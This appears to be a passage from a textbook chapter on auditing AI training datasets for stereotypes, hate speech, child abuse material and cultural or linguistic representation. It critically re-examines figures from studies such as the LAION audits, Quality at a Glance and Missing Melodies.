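*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) scored whole sentences in several text collections and found a neutral or slightly positive tone for most gender, religion and race terms. Terms with "black" were more negative in every collection. That consistency could mean the pattern is widespread on the web, or it could come from the scoring tool. If the tool's dictionary rates the word "black" itself as negative, as in "a black mood", every sentence containing the word gets a lower score regardless of its meaning. Scoring the sentences again with the word masked would show whether the word itself lowers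 the scores.

Penedo and colleagues analysed a random sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb. "Man" was much more frequent than "woman" or "non-binary", and "christian" was more frequent than the five other religious terms they tested. For each identity word, they took the documents containing it and scored the other words by TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. They then subtracted each word's average score across the identity words in the same set.

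The choice of identity words affects the result because each score is compared with the average across those words. "Police" scored 0.014 with "man", 0.012 with "woman" and 0.003 with "non-binary". Penedo and colleagues report it as associated with both "man" and "woman", but this is mainly because "non-binary" lowers the average. If the set contained only "man" and "woman", both scores would be close to the average.

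In the results for religion, "dating" scored 0.212 with "jewish", 0.192 with "christian" and 0.164 with "muslim", but only 0.009 with "atheist". Words such as "singles", "online" and "free" followed the same pattern, which suggests that the associations come from the many dating sites that advertise to people of a particular faith. A model trained on these pages may still learn to connect Jewish people with dating, but a better spam filter would fix this without any change in how people write about Judaism online.

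Selecting pages for their educational value does not necessarily remove stereotypes. Penedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier had selected in this way. In FineWeb, "woman" was associated with "dating", "love" and "family", among other words. In FineWeb-Edu, it was associated with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family", while "man" was associated with "god" and, more weakly, with "war", "great" and "king".

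## Finding hateful, sexual and illegal material

A racist insult, a voyeuristic photograph or an image of child abuse does harm even if it appears once, whereas a caption that mentions a woman's pregnancy does harm only when thousands of similar captions add up to a stereotype. The 2021 hand search of LAION-400M found pornography and scenes of rape but could not measure how common they were. Auditors measure this by running classifiers over large random samples. Illegal images need another method, because the law forbids most auditors to look at them.

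### The hate content rate

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared the captions of LAION-400M with those of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They scored the captions with pysentimiento, a free library of text classifiers. Its hate speech classifier gives each text three scores from 0 to 1, for how hateful it is, whether it targets a particular person or group, and whether it is aggressive. The hate content rate (HCR) at a threshold *t* is

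HCR(*t*) = 100 × (number of sampled texts that score above *t*) / (number of sampled texts)

If a classifier scores 3 captions in 1,000 above 0.5, the rate at that threshold is 0.3%. A higher threshold always gives a lower or equal rate, so a rate means little without its threshold. The rate also depends on the classifier, so two rates are comparable only if the same classifier produced both.

LAION published the smaller dataset as 32 files and the larger one as 128. The researchers drew 100,000 random captions from each file, according to an earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). They used a threshold of 0.5 for the main comparison. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

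| Dataset | Captions sampled | HCR at 0.5 | 95% confidence interval | Flagged captions in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% | About 9,500 |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% | About 44,000 |

The paper gives the same two rates for captions that pass the threshold on any of the three scores and for captions that pass it on the hatefulness score alone. Either hardly any captions passed on the other two scores without also passing on hatefulness, or one pair of figures is mislabelled.

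### How large the increase was

Birhane and colleagues report that hateful content increased by about 12%. They compared the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's:

(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 = 12.2%

The paper gives an increase of 12.26%, presumably calculated from unrounded values, though its printed formula leaves out the division. This figure is deliberately cautious because it is the smallest increase that fits both intervals. The central estimates give an increase of (0.344 − 0.298) / 0.298, or about 15%, with a confidence interval from about 13% to 18%. The usual method would therefore have produced a slightly larger number than the one in the abstract.

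In absolute terms, the increase is 0.046 percentage points. The classifier flags about 34 of every 10,000 captions in the larger dataset and about 30 in the smaller one. The 12% figure is also correct, but a reader who sees only that may well imagine a bigger difference.

The number of flagged captions grew much more than the rate, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mainly because LAION-2B-en is more than five times as large as LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues warn against extrapolation because applying the upper limit from LAION-400M to the larger dataset would have predicted at most 7.1 million flagged captions, at least 0.8 million too few.

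They also calculated a rate for each of the 160 files and compared the two datasets' files. For hatefulness, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group) was 2.64, and statisticians normally call anything above 0.8 large. But this value depends mostly on how many captions the researchers took from each file. With 100,000 captions and a rate of about 0.3%, chance alone makes the files' rates vary by about 0.018 percentage points. Dividing the difference between the averages, 0.046 percentage points, by 0.018 gives about 2.6. With 400,000 captions per file, d would have been roughly twice as large, although the captions would have been no more hateful. The test confirms that the two datasets differ, as the confidence intervals had already shown.

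### Did size cause the increase?

Birhane and colleagues conclude that "scale exacerbates hateful content", but size alone cannot raise the rate of such content. A random fifth of LAION-2B-en would have the same rate as the whole, 0.344%, apart from sampling error. If a larger dataset has a higher rate than a smaller one, its makers must have let in different material.

LAION's makers lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. Birhane and colleagues also suggest that LAION's software may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl when its makers wanted more data.

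The change in threshold could account for the whole increase without being dramatic. Suppose 40% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en score between 0.28 and 0.30, and the other 60% have the same rate as LAION-400M. The newly admitted pairs would then need a rate *x* such that

0.6 × 0.298 + 0.4*x* = 0.344

which gives an *x* of about 0.41%. It is not obvious that captions with lower CLIP scores are more hateful, since CLIP sometimes prefers a demeaning caption to an accurate one. But an auditor could find out cheaply, because LAION lists the CLIP score of every pair. If the rate among pairs above 0.30 is still about 0.344%, the threshold is not the cause.

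Scale may still be indirectly responsible, because developers who want five times as much data from the same web may have to accept material they would otherwise have rejected. This seems plausible, but the audit is weak evidence for it because its 16 million captions come from only two datasets, built in different years with different filters. A test would need several datasets of different sizes built to the same rules.

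### What the classifier flags

The classifier may also be flagging something other than hate. Birhane and colleagues print five captions as random examples, with their scores. Two describe violent or degrading pornography. One is a political headline claiming that government money will go to illegal immigrants, which scores 0.90 for hatefulness. Another jokes that a man should burn his trousers and scores 0.52 for aggression, and an advert for a personalised T-shirt scores 0.56 for being targeted. The last two would count as failures under the rule that any score above 0.5 is enough. Five examples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the label "hate" covers a mixed group of captions.

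Girrbach and colleagues, who ran the same classifier on all the captions in their copy of LAION-400M, also found that a large portion of the high hatefulness scores came from sexual content. The increase between the two datasets could therefore be partly due to more pornography, which would still be a problem but would need a different remedy.

False positives could distort the comparison in either direction. If 0.2 percentage points of each rate were harmless captions, the true rates would be 0.098% and 0.144%, an increase of 47%. If the newer dataset had more joke T-shirts, there might be no increase in hate. To check, people could label about 400 flagged captions from each dataset, enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within five percentage points. They would also need to label a sample of unflagged captions to estimate how much hate the classifier misses.

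Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one classifier and knew of no research on how it handles different varieties of English. They ask others to repeat the comparison with other classifiers. They showed that the larger dataset has the higher rate at every threshold, so the direction of the result does not depend on their choice of 0.5.

### Hate scores for women and men

Girrbach and colleagues found a higher rate of hate content for images showing only women than for images showing only men, on all three scores. This seems to conflict with their finding that captions of men are more often negative, which also held with pysentimiento's own sentiment classifier.

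A sentiment classifier and a hate speech classifier measure different things. "Man jailed for murder of neighbour" is negative but expresses no hatred of men, while the title of a pornographic video may be mostly compliments and still be degrading. If many captions of men come from news reports and many captions of women come from pornography, the captions of men would be expected to score as more negative and those of women as more hateful.

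The hate scores also compare the sexes unfairly. Girrbach and colleagues point out that the classifier learned from hate speech against women and immigrants, so it probably recognises an insult to a woman more readily than the same insult to a man. An auditor could measure this by swapping the gendered words in a few thousand captions and scoring them again. If "stupid woman" scored 0.8 and "stupid man" 0.4, the classifier would account for part of the gap between women's and men's scores in the dataset. The scores are therefore better evidence that many captions of women are sexual or hostile than that captions of men are free of hostility.

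### Safe pictures with hateful captions

LAION's makers gave each picture a safety score so that users could remove sexual or otherwise unsafe ones. In LAION-2B-en the score runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and they recommended excluding pictures that score 0.5 or more. A classifier computes the score from the picture alone. Birhane and colleagues compared these scores with the hate scores of the captions. The percentages below are sums of the bands in their results.

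| Safety score of the picture | Captions above 0.5 for hateful | For targeted | For aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (unsafe) | 6.25% | 2.71% | 0.22% |
| Below 0.5 (safe) | 0.24% | 0.03% | Close to 0% |

An unsafe picture is about 26 times as likely as a safe one to have a hateful caption, so the picture filter does catch some hateful text. Birhane and colleagues describe what it leaves as "trace amounts", which is fair for the rate but understates how much hateful text remains. Hateful captions accompany 0.24% of the safe pictures and 0.344% of all pictures, which implies that about 1.7% of the pictures scored as unsafe. Safe pictures with hateful captions therefore make up 0.983 × 0.24%, or 0.236%, of the dataset. That is about 5.5 million of its 2.32 billion pairs, and more than two thirds of the hateful captions. Even if 3% of the pictures were unsafe, the share that LAION's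 makers reported for LAION-5B as a whole, more than half of the hateful captions would remain after filtering.

When the researchers read some of the remaining captions, they found extremely toxic ones, including references to sexual violence against women, attached to inoffensive pictures. A picture filter cannot catch these, and a caption filter misses pornographic images with harmless captions, such as "holiday photo 12". Birhane and colleagues recommend using both, though two filters also remove more harmless material than one, and that loss can affect some groups more than others.

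LAION's makers reported that the picture classifier was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter for rare material. If 3% of pictures are unsafe, a program that calls every picture safe is 97% accurate but catches none of the unsafe ones. An auditor also needs to know what share of unsafe pictures the filter catches and what share of its flags are correct.

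Birhane and colleagues also object to fixed thresholds, because a developer of illustrations for children's stories needs a stricter threshold than a developer of stock photographs. They want dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several classifiers and report what each threshold removes. This is sensible for legal material, but it does not help with sexual pictures published without consent, because a classifier that estimates whether a picture is sexual cannot tell whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

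### Web pages and captions

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) estimated that roughly 4 to 5% of the web text in Common Crawl contained hate speech, more than ten times the rate found in the captions of either LAION dataset. These rates are not directly comparable, because the two audits used different classifiers and a web page is much longer than a caption, so it has more chances to contain something hateful.

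Length can have a large effect. If each caption-length passage had a 0.3% chance of being hateful, independently of the others, a page of 15 such passages would have a 4.4% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁵) of containing at least one hateful passage. The actual effect is smaller because hateful passages cluster on the same pages. A fair comparison would run the same classifier over passages of equal length from both sources and report the rate per passage.

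### Child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published the results of a search for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, parts of which had been used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known images of abuse, as well as new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media reported totals of 3,226 suspected instances and 1,008 that outside parties had validated.

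A random sample would probably have missed all 3,226 items. A sample of 384,000 items, large enough to measure a hate rate of 0.1%, would have about a four in five chance of containing none of them.

Thiel relied mainly on fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of the fingerprints of images they have confirmed as abuse. If the fingerprint of an image in a dataset is on the list, the auditor can identify the image without opening it. Some fingerprints match only exact copies of a file, while others also match resized or slightly altered copies. British border officers use the same principle to check a phone in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The officer receives an alert but does not see the image.

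Fingerprints can identify only images that someone has already reported, so Thiel also used classifiers and image comparisons to find candidates, which still needed outside confirmation. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the search covered more than 32 million entries, a small part of the dataset, and that the researchers called their count "a significant undercount". Dividing 1,008 by 32 million would not give a rate for LAION-5B, because the entries checked may not resemble the rest.

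The researchers did not look at the abuse images themselves. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could. This protects the researchers and avoids exposing victims to more viewers. It also means that other researchers cannot check the findings in the usual way, by looking at the examples, and have to trust the organisations that confirmed them.

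The images might have come to light sooner. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that developers had been reporting at least some of them in online forums since April 2023, when LAION-5B had been public for about a year.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M. It told Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and wanted to make sure the datasets were safe before republishing them. The withdrawal stopped new downloads from LAION, but people who had already downloaded the pictures kept their copies, and some may unknowingly have illegal images. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center says an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data.

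In 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after working with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Internet Watch Foundation. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists, including the 1,008 from Thiel's audit.

That is fewer than the 3,226 suspected instances. Some of the suspected images may have been legal, and some links may have been counted more than once. Others may be illegal images that no partner had on its list. LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, described the dataset as cleaned of links to suspected material known to its partners. That description is accurate, but it does not mean the dataset is free of abuse images. The matching has to be repeated because the lists grow as investigators identify more images.

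The problem also occurs in datasets smaller than LAION-5B. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding child sexual abuse material in NudeNet, a collection of pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Developers use such detectors to clean other datasets, so people trying to make training data safer may have downloaded illegal images themselves.

### Who may look

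Most harmful material becomes easier to measure when more people examine it, but examining child sexual abuse images can itself be a crime. 404 Media reports that most institutions in the United States, including Thiel's team, cannot legally view such images, even to verify them. The team followed guidance from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and left confirmation to the Canadian centre. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation is one of the few organisations licensed to search for this material online, according to the campaign group CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025).

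The same laws have also discouraged developers from testing their models, because a developer who tests a safeguard may commit an offence if the safeguard fails. The British Home Office says in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI system can produce such images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented.

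Parliament has passed a partial solution. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to create a defence for authorised testers. It covers offences that include making and possessing indecent photographs of children. Once the government has drafted regulations and Parliament has approved them, the Secretary of State can authorise individual testers, attach conditions and charge fees. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have made any regulations, so developers could not yet rely on the defence.

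Even with regulations in place, the defence might not protect someone auditing a dataset. The Act defines testing as finding out whether technology may have been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create it. Auditing a dataset means finding out what it already contains. The Act also covers activities "in connection with" testing, and one could argue that these include examining a model's training data, since offenders do adapt models by training them on abuse images. But an auditor would be unwise to rely on that argument without legal advice, because the penalty for being wrong is severe.

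For now, an auditor without special authority should leave the search for illegal images to organisations that are allowed to do it. It is safest to involve them before downloading any pictures, because they can compare the dataset's links with their lists without the auditor acquiring any images. Anyone who comes across a suspected image by accident should report it to one of these organisations, and should not copy it or send it to a colleague. Many audits can avoid most of the risk by leaving out the pictures. Birhane and colleagues measured hate speech from captions alone, using only LAION's published tables.

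## Measuring culture through languages, countries and recordings

Scraped datasets have no field for the culture an item belongs to, and people would often disagree about what to enter in one. A photograph of a Sikh wedding in Toronto could count as Canadian, Punjabi, Sikh or all three. Auditors therefore count stand-ins, which are features that tend to go with a culture and that the dataset records or software can detect.

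| Stand-in | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Who could have written or read a text | Differences among speakers of one language; translations of foreign material |
| Country of a website | Where the publisher registered the address | Sites on .com and similar addresses |
| Country of a picture | Where the camera was | Who held it, and whom it shows |
| Country of a dataset's creator | Who chose what to collect | Whose voices or pictures the data contain |
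| Dialect or accent | Region and background within a language | People who switch to the standard form when they write or record |
| Musical genre | A tradition's scales, rhythms and instruments | Traditions under a broad label such as "folk" |
| Objects shown | Visible customs, such as dress and buildings | Daily life that looks much the same everywhere |

A national domain, such as .ke for Kenya, is an easy way to identify a website's country, but many sites don't use one. In a 2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted 42% of web addresses under national domains and 55% under generic ones such as .com, which don't indicate a region. National domains can also mislead. For example, .tv belongs to Tuvalu, but video sites all over the world use it.

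Genre labels tend to be too broad. *Noise2Music* (2023), a paper on generating music from written descriptions, warns that "Latin music" covers many cultures and styles. It adds that a piece may sound authentic to people outside a tradition because they lack the training to hear what is wrong. An auditor who labels recordings from unfamiliar traditions has the same problem.

### The countries behind the pictures

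Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2017) carried out an early geographic audit, *No Classification without Representation*. They examined ImageNet and Open Images, a list of about nine million links to openly licensed pictures. Neither dataset records where its pictures come from, so the researchers inferred the country from accompanying text and information about the web address.

Researchers could identify the country of origin for roughly two million of the Open Images pictures. Of these, more than 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India, though each had nearly a fifth of the world's population. In ImageNet, researchers could locate a smaller proportion of the pictures. About 45% of those came from the United States, and again about 1% from China and 2% from India.

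The missing locations leave a lot of room for error. If none of the other seven million Open Images pictures were American, the American share would be about 7%, and if all of them were, it would be about 85%. Neither extreme is plausible, but software may interpret English clues more easily, which would inflate the American share. The broad finding probably holds, because India's share would have to be about nine times higher to match its population.

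Shankar and colleagues also asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures on the web from communities they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled their pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. In every case the researchers checked, the classifier had relied on the face rather than the clothing. For some labels, such as "infielder", a position in baseball, the people in Hyderabad could not find pictures from their own communities. The list of categories was itself partly American, which counting the pictures from each country would not reveal.

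Aubin and colleagues tried to label culture directly in MONET and found that European and North American settings dominate. They told their model to infer a cultural origin only from visible evidence, such as local dress or traditional buildings, and not from colours alone.

The instruction prevents some wild guesses but introduces its own bias. The model should answer "unknown" for an accountant in a suit in a Lagos office, because the image has no visible evidence that it is African, but it would label a dancer in traditional costume as African. The images labelled African would then look more traditional than the dataset's African images as a whole. An auditor who used these labels to rebalance MONET could easily reinforce the stereotype.

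The list of cultural origins also mixes labels for whole continents, such as "african" and "asian", with narrower ones, such as "italian", "caribbean" and "southwestern american". A picture from Naples could fit either "italian" or "european", so the totals depend partly on which label the model assigns.

Aubin and colleagues left out the non-English part of LAION-5B because they considered translation a more reliable way to get captions in many languages. Translation may be more reliable for captions, but translating an English caption into Hindi doesn't add the images that Hindi websites publish. A dataset with captions in fifty languages can therefore still consist mostly of images from English-language websites.

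### How much of the web is in each language

Language is the most common stand-in for culture in text datasets because software can detect it with little computation. Common Crawl uses CLD2, which recognises 160 languages and can report up to three per page, but the published statistics count only the first. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages therefore cannot appear in the statistics.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, takes smaller languages' shares of web pages from Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, for 0.0046%. Gujarati speakers are about 0.8% of the world's population, some 60 times their language's share of the pages. The total in the report's title is much less reliable,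 because the report has sourced speaker counts for only seven of the 122 languages.

These shares measure how much of the text is in a language, not how much of it that language's speakers wrote. Many Gujarati speakers also write in English or Hindi, so a dataset could contain plenty of text by them and very little Gujarati. Such a dataset would still be a poor basis for a model that has to answer in Gujarati.

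Estimates of how much of the web is in each language also differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of web pages and Chinese for 19%. The first source counts sites and the second counts pages, and a site in seven languages can be counted in several ways. A dataset that was 45% English would have a slightly smaller share of English than the web by the first estimate, and more than twice the web's share by the second.

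### Reading a hundred lines

The accuracy of a language share also depends on whether the text is in the language on its label. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked this by reading text from 205 collections, each for one language, in five large multilingual datasets. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text from Common Crawl. The other three are parallel datasets, which pair each line with its supposed translation and are used to train translation software.

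The researchers recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages well. For each collection they drew 100 random lines, or every line if there were fewer than 100, and one person judged each line. A line could be correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as a string of product codes. Parallel data had a further category for pairs of lines that were in the right languages but differed in meaning. In one such pair, the English line was "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" and the Kikongo line meant that Paris is the capital of France. The volunteers also marked correct lines that were only single words or boilerplate, and flagged offensive and pornographic text.

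The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 collections, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. Much of mC4's "Shona", a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi, from Ghana. In 11 of the languages in CCAligned, a parallel dataset, more than 10% of the sampled lines were pornographic.

| Dataset | Collections audited | Correct lines, counting each language equally | Correct lines, weighting languages by size |
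|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% |

The difference between the two averages explains how these errors went unnoticed. Suppose a dataset has 99 million correct lines of English and one million lines labelled Wolof, none of them in Wolof. Then 99% of all lines are correct, but the average accuracy across the two languages is 50%. A developer who inspects random lines from the whole dataset will see almost nothing wrong. In mC4, a random line has a 63% chance of being in one of the eight largest languages, where nearly all the lines are correct.

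A sample of 100 lines is small but large enough to find problems of this size. If half the sampled lines are correct, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. If none are correct, the true share could still be as high as 3%, so Kreutzer and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they describe the 15 collections as having no usable text. They also chose mainly the smallest collections and the languages for which they had speakers, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all the languages in these datasets.

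"Quality at a Glance" argues that auditors need not always know the language. In CCAligned, people who did not speak a language agreed with proficient speakers on whether a line was correct 79% of the time, and checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours. This method is good enough to reject a collection full of product codes, but less useful for distinguishing closely related languages. Even the proficient volunteers were unsure how to label text in a neighbouring dialect.

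Removing the bad lines automatically can also remove correct ones. When the researchers applied a better language detector to CCAligned's Lingala, the share of correct lines rose from 8% to 80%, but the filtering also removed half of the correct lines. Detectors also need better tests. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) presents one that Common Crawl and its partners released in early 2026. It contains more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by members of language communities.

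Kreutzer and colleagues call the wider danger "representation washing". A dataset that lists 100 languages gives an impression of progress even if 30 of the collections are unusable, and people may then put their effort elsewhere. Correct text can create the same impression, since a hotel advert translated from English into flawless Somali has little to do with Somali culture. Their audit did not measure how much of the text was machine-translated.

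### More languages, equal concentration

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to see whether representation had improved over time (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*). The number of languages covered rose steadily to 608, and the number of countries with organisations contributing datasets rose steadily to 67. However, the relative shares of languages and countries had hardly become more equal since 2013.

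They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If *x*ᵢ is the amount of data in language *i*, *n* the number of languages and *x̄* the average amount, then

G = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of languages. G is 0 if every language has the same amount and close to 1 if one has nearly everything. When one language has a share *s* and the others divide the rest equally, the formula simplifies to *s* − 1/*n*.

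Suppose a collection has 900 hours of English speech and 100 hours split equally among nine other languages. G is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Volunteers then record ten new languages while companies add more English, until the collection has 1,700 hours of English and 300 hours split equally among 19 other languages. The number of languages has doubled, and the average for languages other than English has risen from about 11 hours to about 16, but G is still 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80.

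The example also shows a weakness of the measure. English fell from 90% of the hours to 85%, which many people would call an improvement. If the calculation had counted the ten missing languages as zero hours each from the start, G would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. An auditor who reports a Gini coefficient should therefore state whether absent groups count as zeros, and also report the largest group's share.

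For the countries of the organisations that made the datasets, Longpre and colleagues found these values:

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Share of data from North America and Europe | 93% | 61% | 60% |
| Share from Africa or from South America | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |

Video datasets became somewhat more varied by country, but the change was not statistically significant. The variety of language families in text datasets did improve. The samples of 95 speech and 104 video datasets were small enough that a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected, so the evidence for persistent inequality is stronger than the evidence for no change at all.

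These figures measure who makes datasets, which is only loosely related to who appears in them. Longpre and colleagues assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a dataset of Yoruba speakers recorded by an American university counts as American. A single dataset can also greatly change a continent's share. Asian organisations account for 39% of speech hours, mostly because of YODAS. The text figures cover only post-training datasets, so they exclude Common Crawl and FineWeb.

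### Voices and accents

A recording reveals more about a speaker than a transcript does, but most audio datasets document little of this information. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) identified 175 audio datasets in a year's worth of research papers and examined nine of the largest and most widely used in depth. Two of the nine document accents, three document gender, and none document race, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. Of the 77 speech datasets checked for language, 50 were entirely in English.

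The auditors counted gender and religious terms in transcripts and song lyrics. "Man" occurred two to ten times as often as "woman" in every dataset except Mozilla Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud. "Nonbinary" occurred 24 times. "Muslim" occurred about a thousand times, less than a third as often as "Christian". Measured by pointwise mutual information, words for women were more strongly associated with "baby", "beauty" and a sexist insult, and words for men with "dead" and "power".

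These counts describe what people talk about, not who is speaking. A woman who reads a Victorian novel aloud for LibriVox, a library of volunteer recordings, may say "man" hundreds of times. Many of LibriVox's books are more than a century old, which also helps to explain why its transcripts contain thousands of racist and homophobic terms. The auditors could have used a classifier to infer gender from the voices, but it would have had the same problem as perceived gender in pictures. Accent is even harder to recover from a transcript, because people reading the same sentence in Glasgow and Mumbai produce identical text.

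The auditors found some stereotypes only by listening to the recordings. In AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second YouTube clips, they found non-Western music tagged "funny music". They do not report how often this happened, and counting the cases would require listeners who know the musical traditions.

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, checked how speakers had described their own gender in six English datasets that researchers use, or might use, to test fairness. Transgender and non-binary people made up between 0% and 1.44% of the speakers in each dataset. The highest share, about 80 people, was in Meta's Casual Conversations v2. The Edinburgh accents dataset had one such speaker out of 122. Common Voice had none among 94,911, although it offered both labels and anyone with a microphone could contribute.

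A zero here means that nobody declared one of these identities, not that nobody had one. Some people may prefer not to attach such a label to a public recording of their voice. Sheppard and colleagues also note that a transgender woman may regard herself simply as female, yet Common Voice made people choose a single label. The audit could not count gay, lesbian or bisexual speakers because the datasets do not record sexual orientation. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many queer people were recorded, but they show that nobody could use these datasets to measure reliably whether a speech recogniser fails transgender speakers.

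Meta's Fairspeech dataset offered speakers a non-binary option, but its makers left out those who chose it because there were too few and they did not want "to show skewed results". Leaving an unreliable average out of a results table is reasonable, but leaving out the recordings as well prevents anyone from combining them with other small samples.

### Musical traditions

In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) surveyed 152 music dataset papers and labelled the datasets by genre and region. They report that the datasets contain more than a million hours of music, about 86% of it from the Global North, in which they include East Asia. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

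| Region of the music | Hours | Share | Hours per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,128 | 53% | 8.2 |
| East Asia | 2,818 | 25% | 1.7 |
| America, without Latin America | 922 | 8% | 1.6 |
| South Asia | 589 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Middle East | 570 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Latin America | 333 | 3% | 0.5 |
| Central Asia | 57 | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Oceania | 42 | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| Africa | 27.5 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

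Relative to population, the datasets contain about 360 times as much European music as African music. But the table, and therefore the 86%, covers only about 11,500 hours, roughly 1% of the million hours in the survey. The rest is labeled by genre but not by region, and more than 400,000 of those hours are pop and rock. Much of that is probably American or British, which would make the true imbalance even greater, but the survey doesn't include the data needed to check.

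Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that population is also a debatable baseline for music, because several traditions coexist in every country. They also tried online popularity as a baseline. The most-watched songs from Europe had 2.4 billion YouTube views, compared with 149 billion for American songs, so European music looks over-represented by that baseline too. They suggest this is partly because European classical music is often free of copyright.

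The format of the data can exclude a musical tradition before anyone chooses a recording. About half of the music generation papers in the survey work with written notes instead of sound. Most formats for written notes assume the twelve pitches of a piano octave, but Arabic maqam music uses intervals that fall between them, and Indian ragas depend on slides and ornaments. Converting a thousand hours of maqam recordings to piano notes would remove much of what distinguishes the music. *Who Gets Heard* (2025), a paper on fairness in music systems, lists extending MIDI, the standard format for notes, to non-Western traditions as remaining work.

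### When inclusion becomes extraction

Agnew and colleagues warn that filling these gaps with more data from the missing groups "can often be predatory", because the people recorded may get more surveillance, products that work badly and less control over their own culture. Their example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Māori critics accused the company of training it on recordings of their language without permission, and Whisper then transcribed the language incorrectly. An audit that only counted languages would have treated those recordings as progress.

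The risks are greater for some groups than for others. Sheppard and colleagues fear that labelled recordings of queer speakers could help someone build software that guesses sexual orientation from a voice. They point out that a voice is hard to make anonymous, and cite the idea of data colonialism, in which institutions take people's data and those people lose control of it.

The proposed remedy is community control, in which the people in the data, or an organisation they trust, decide who may use the data and for what. The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus (MAGES) is a small example. Researchers who belong to the queer community recruited 14 speakers by word of mouth and social media and let them describe their gender in their own words. Anyone who wants the recordings must first discuss their plans with the lead researcher. Community control can also improve the data, because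 speakers of a language notice errors that outsiders miss.

It has drawbacks. Fourteen speakers are far too few to train a general speech recogniser; Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Restricted access makes independent audits harder. It is also unclear who may decide for a community, particularly when a language has millions of speakers who disagree. If a group stays out of the data entirely, its members may have to use products that understand them badly, whether or not they wanted to take part.

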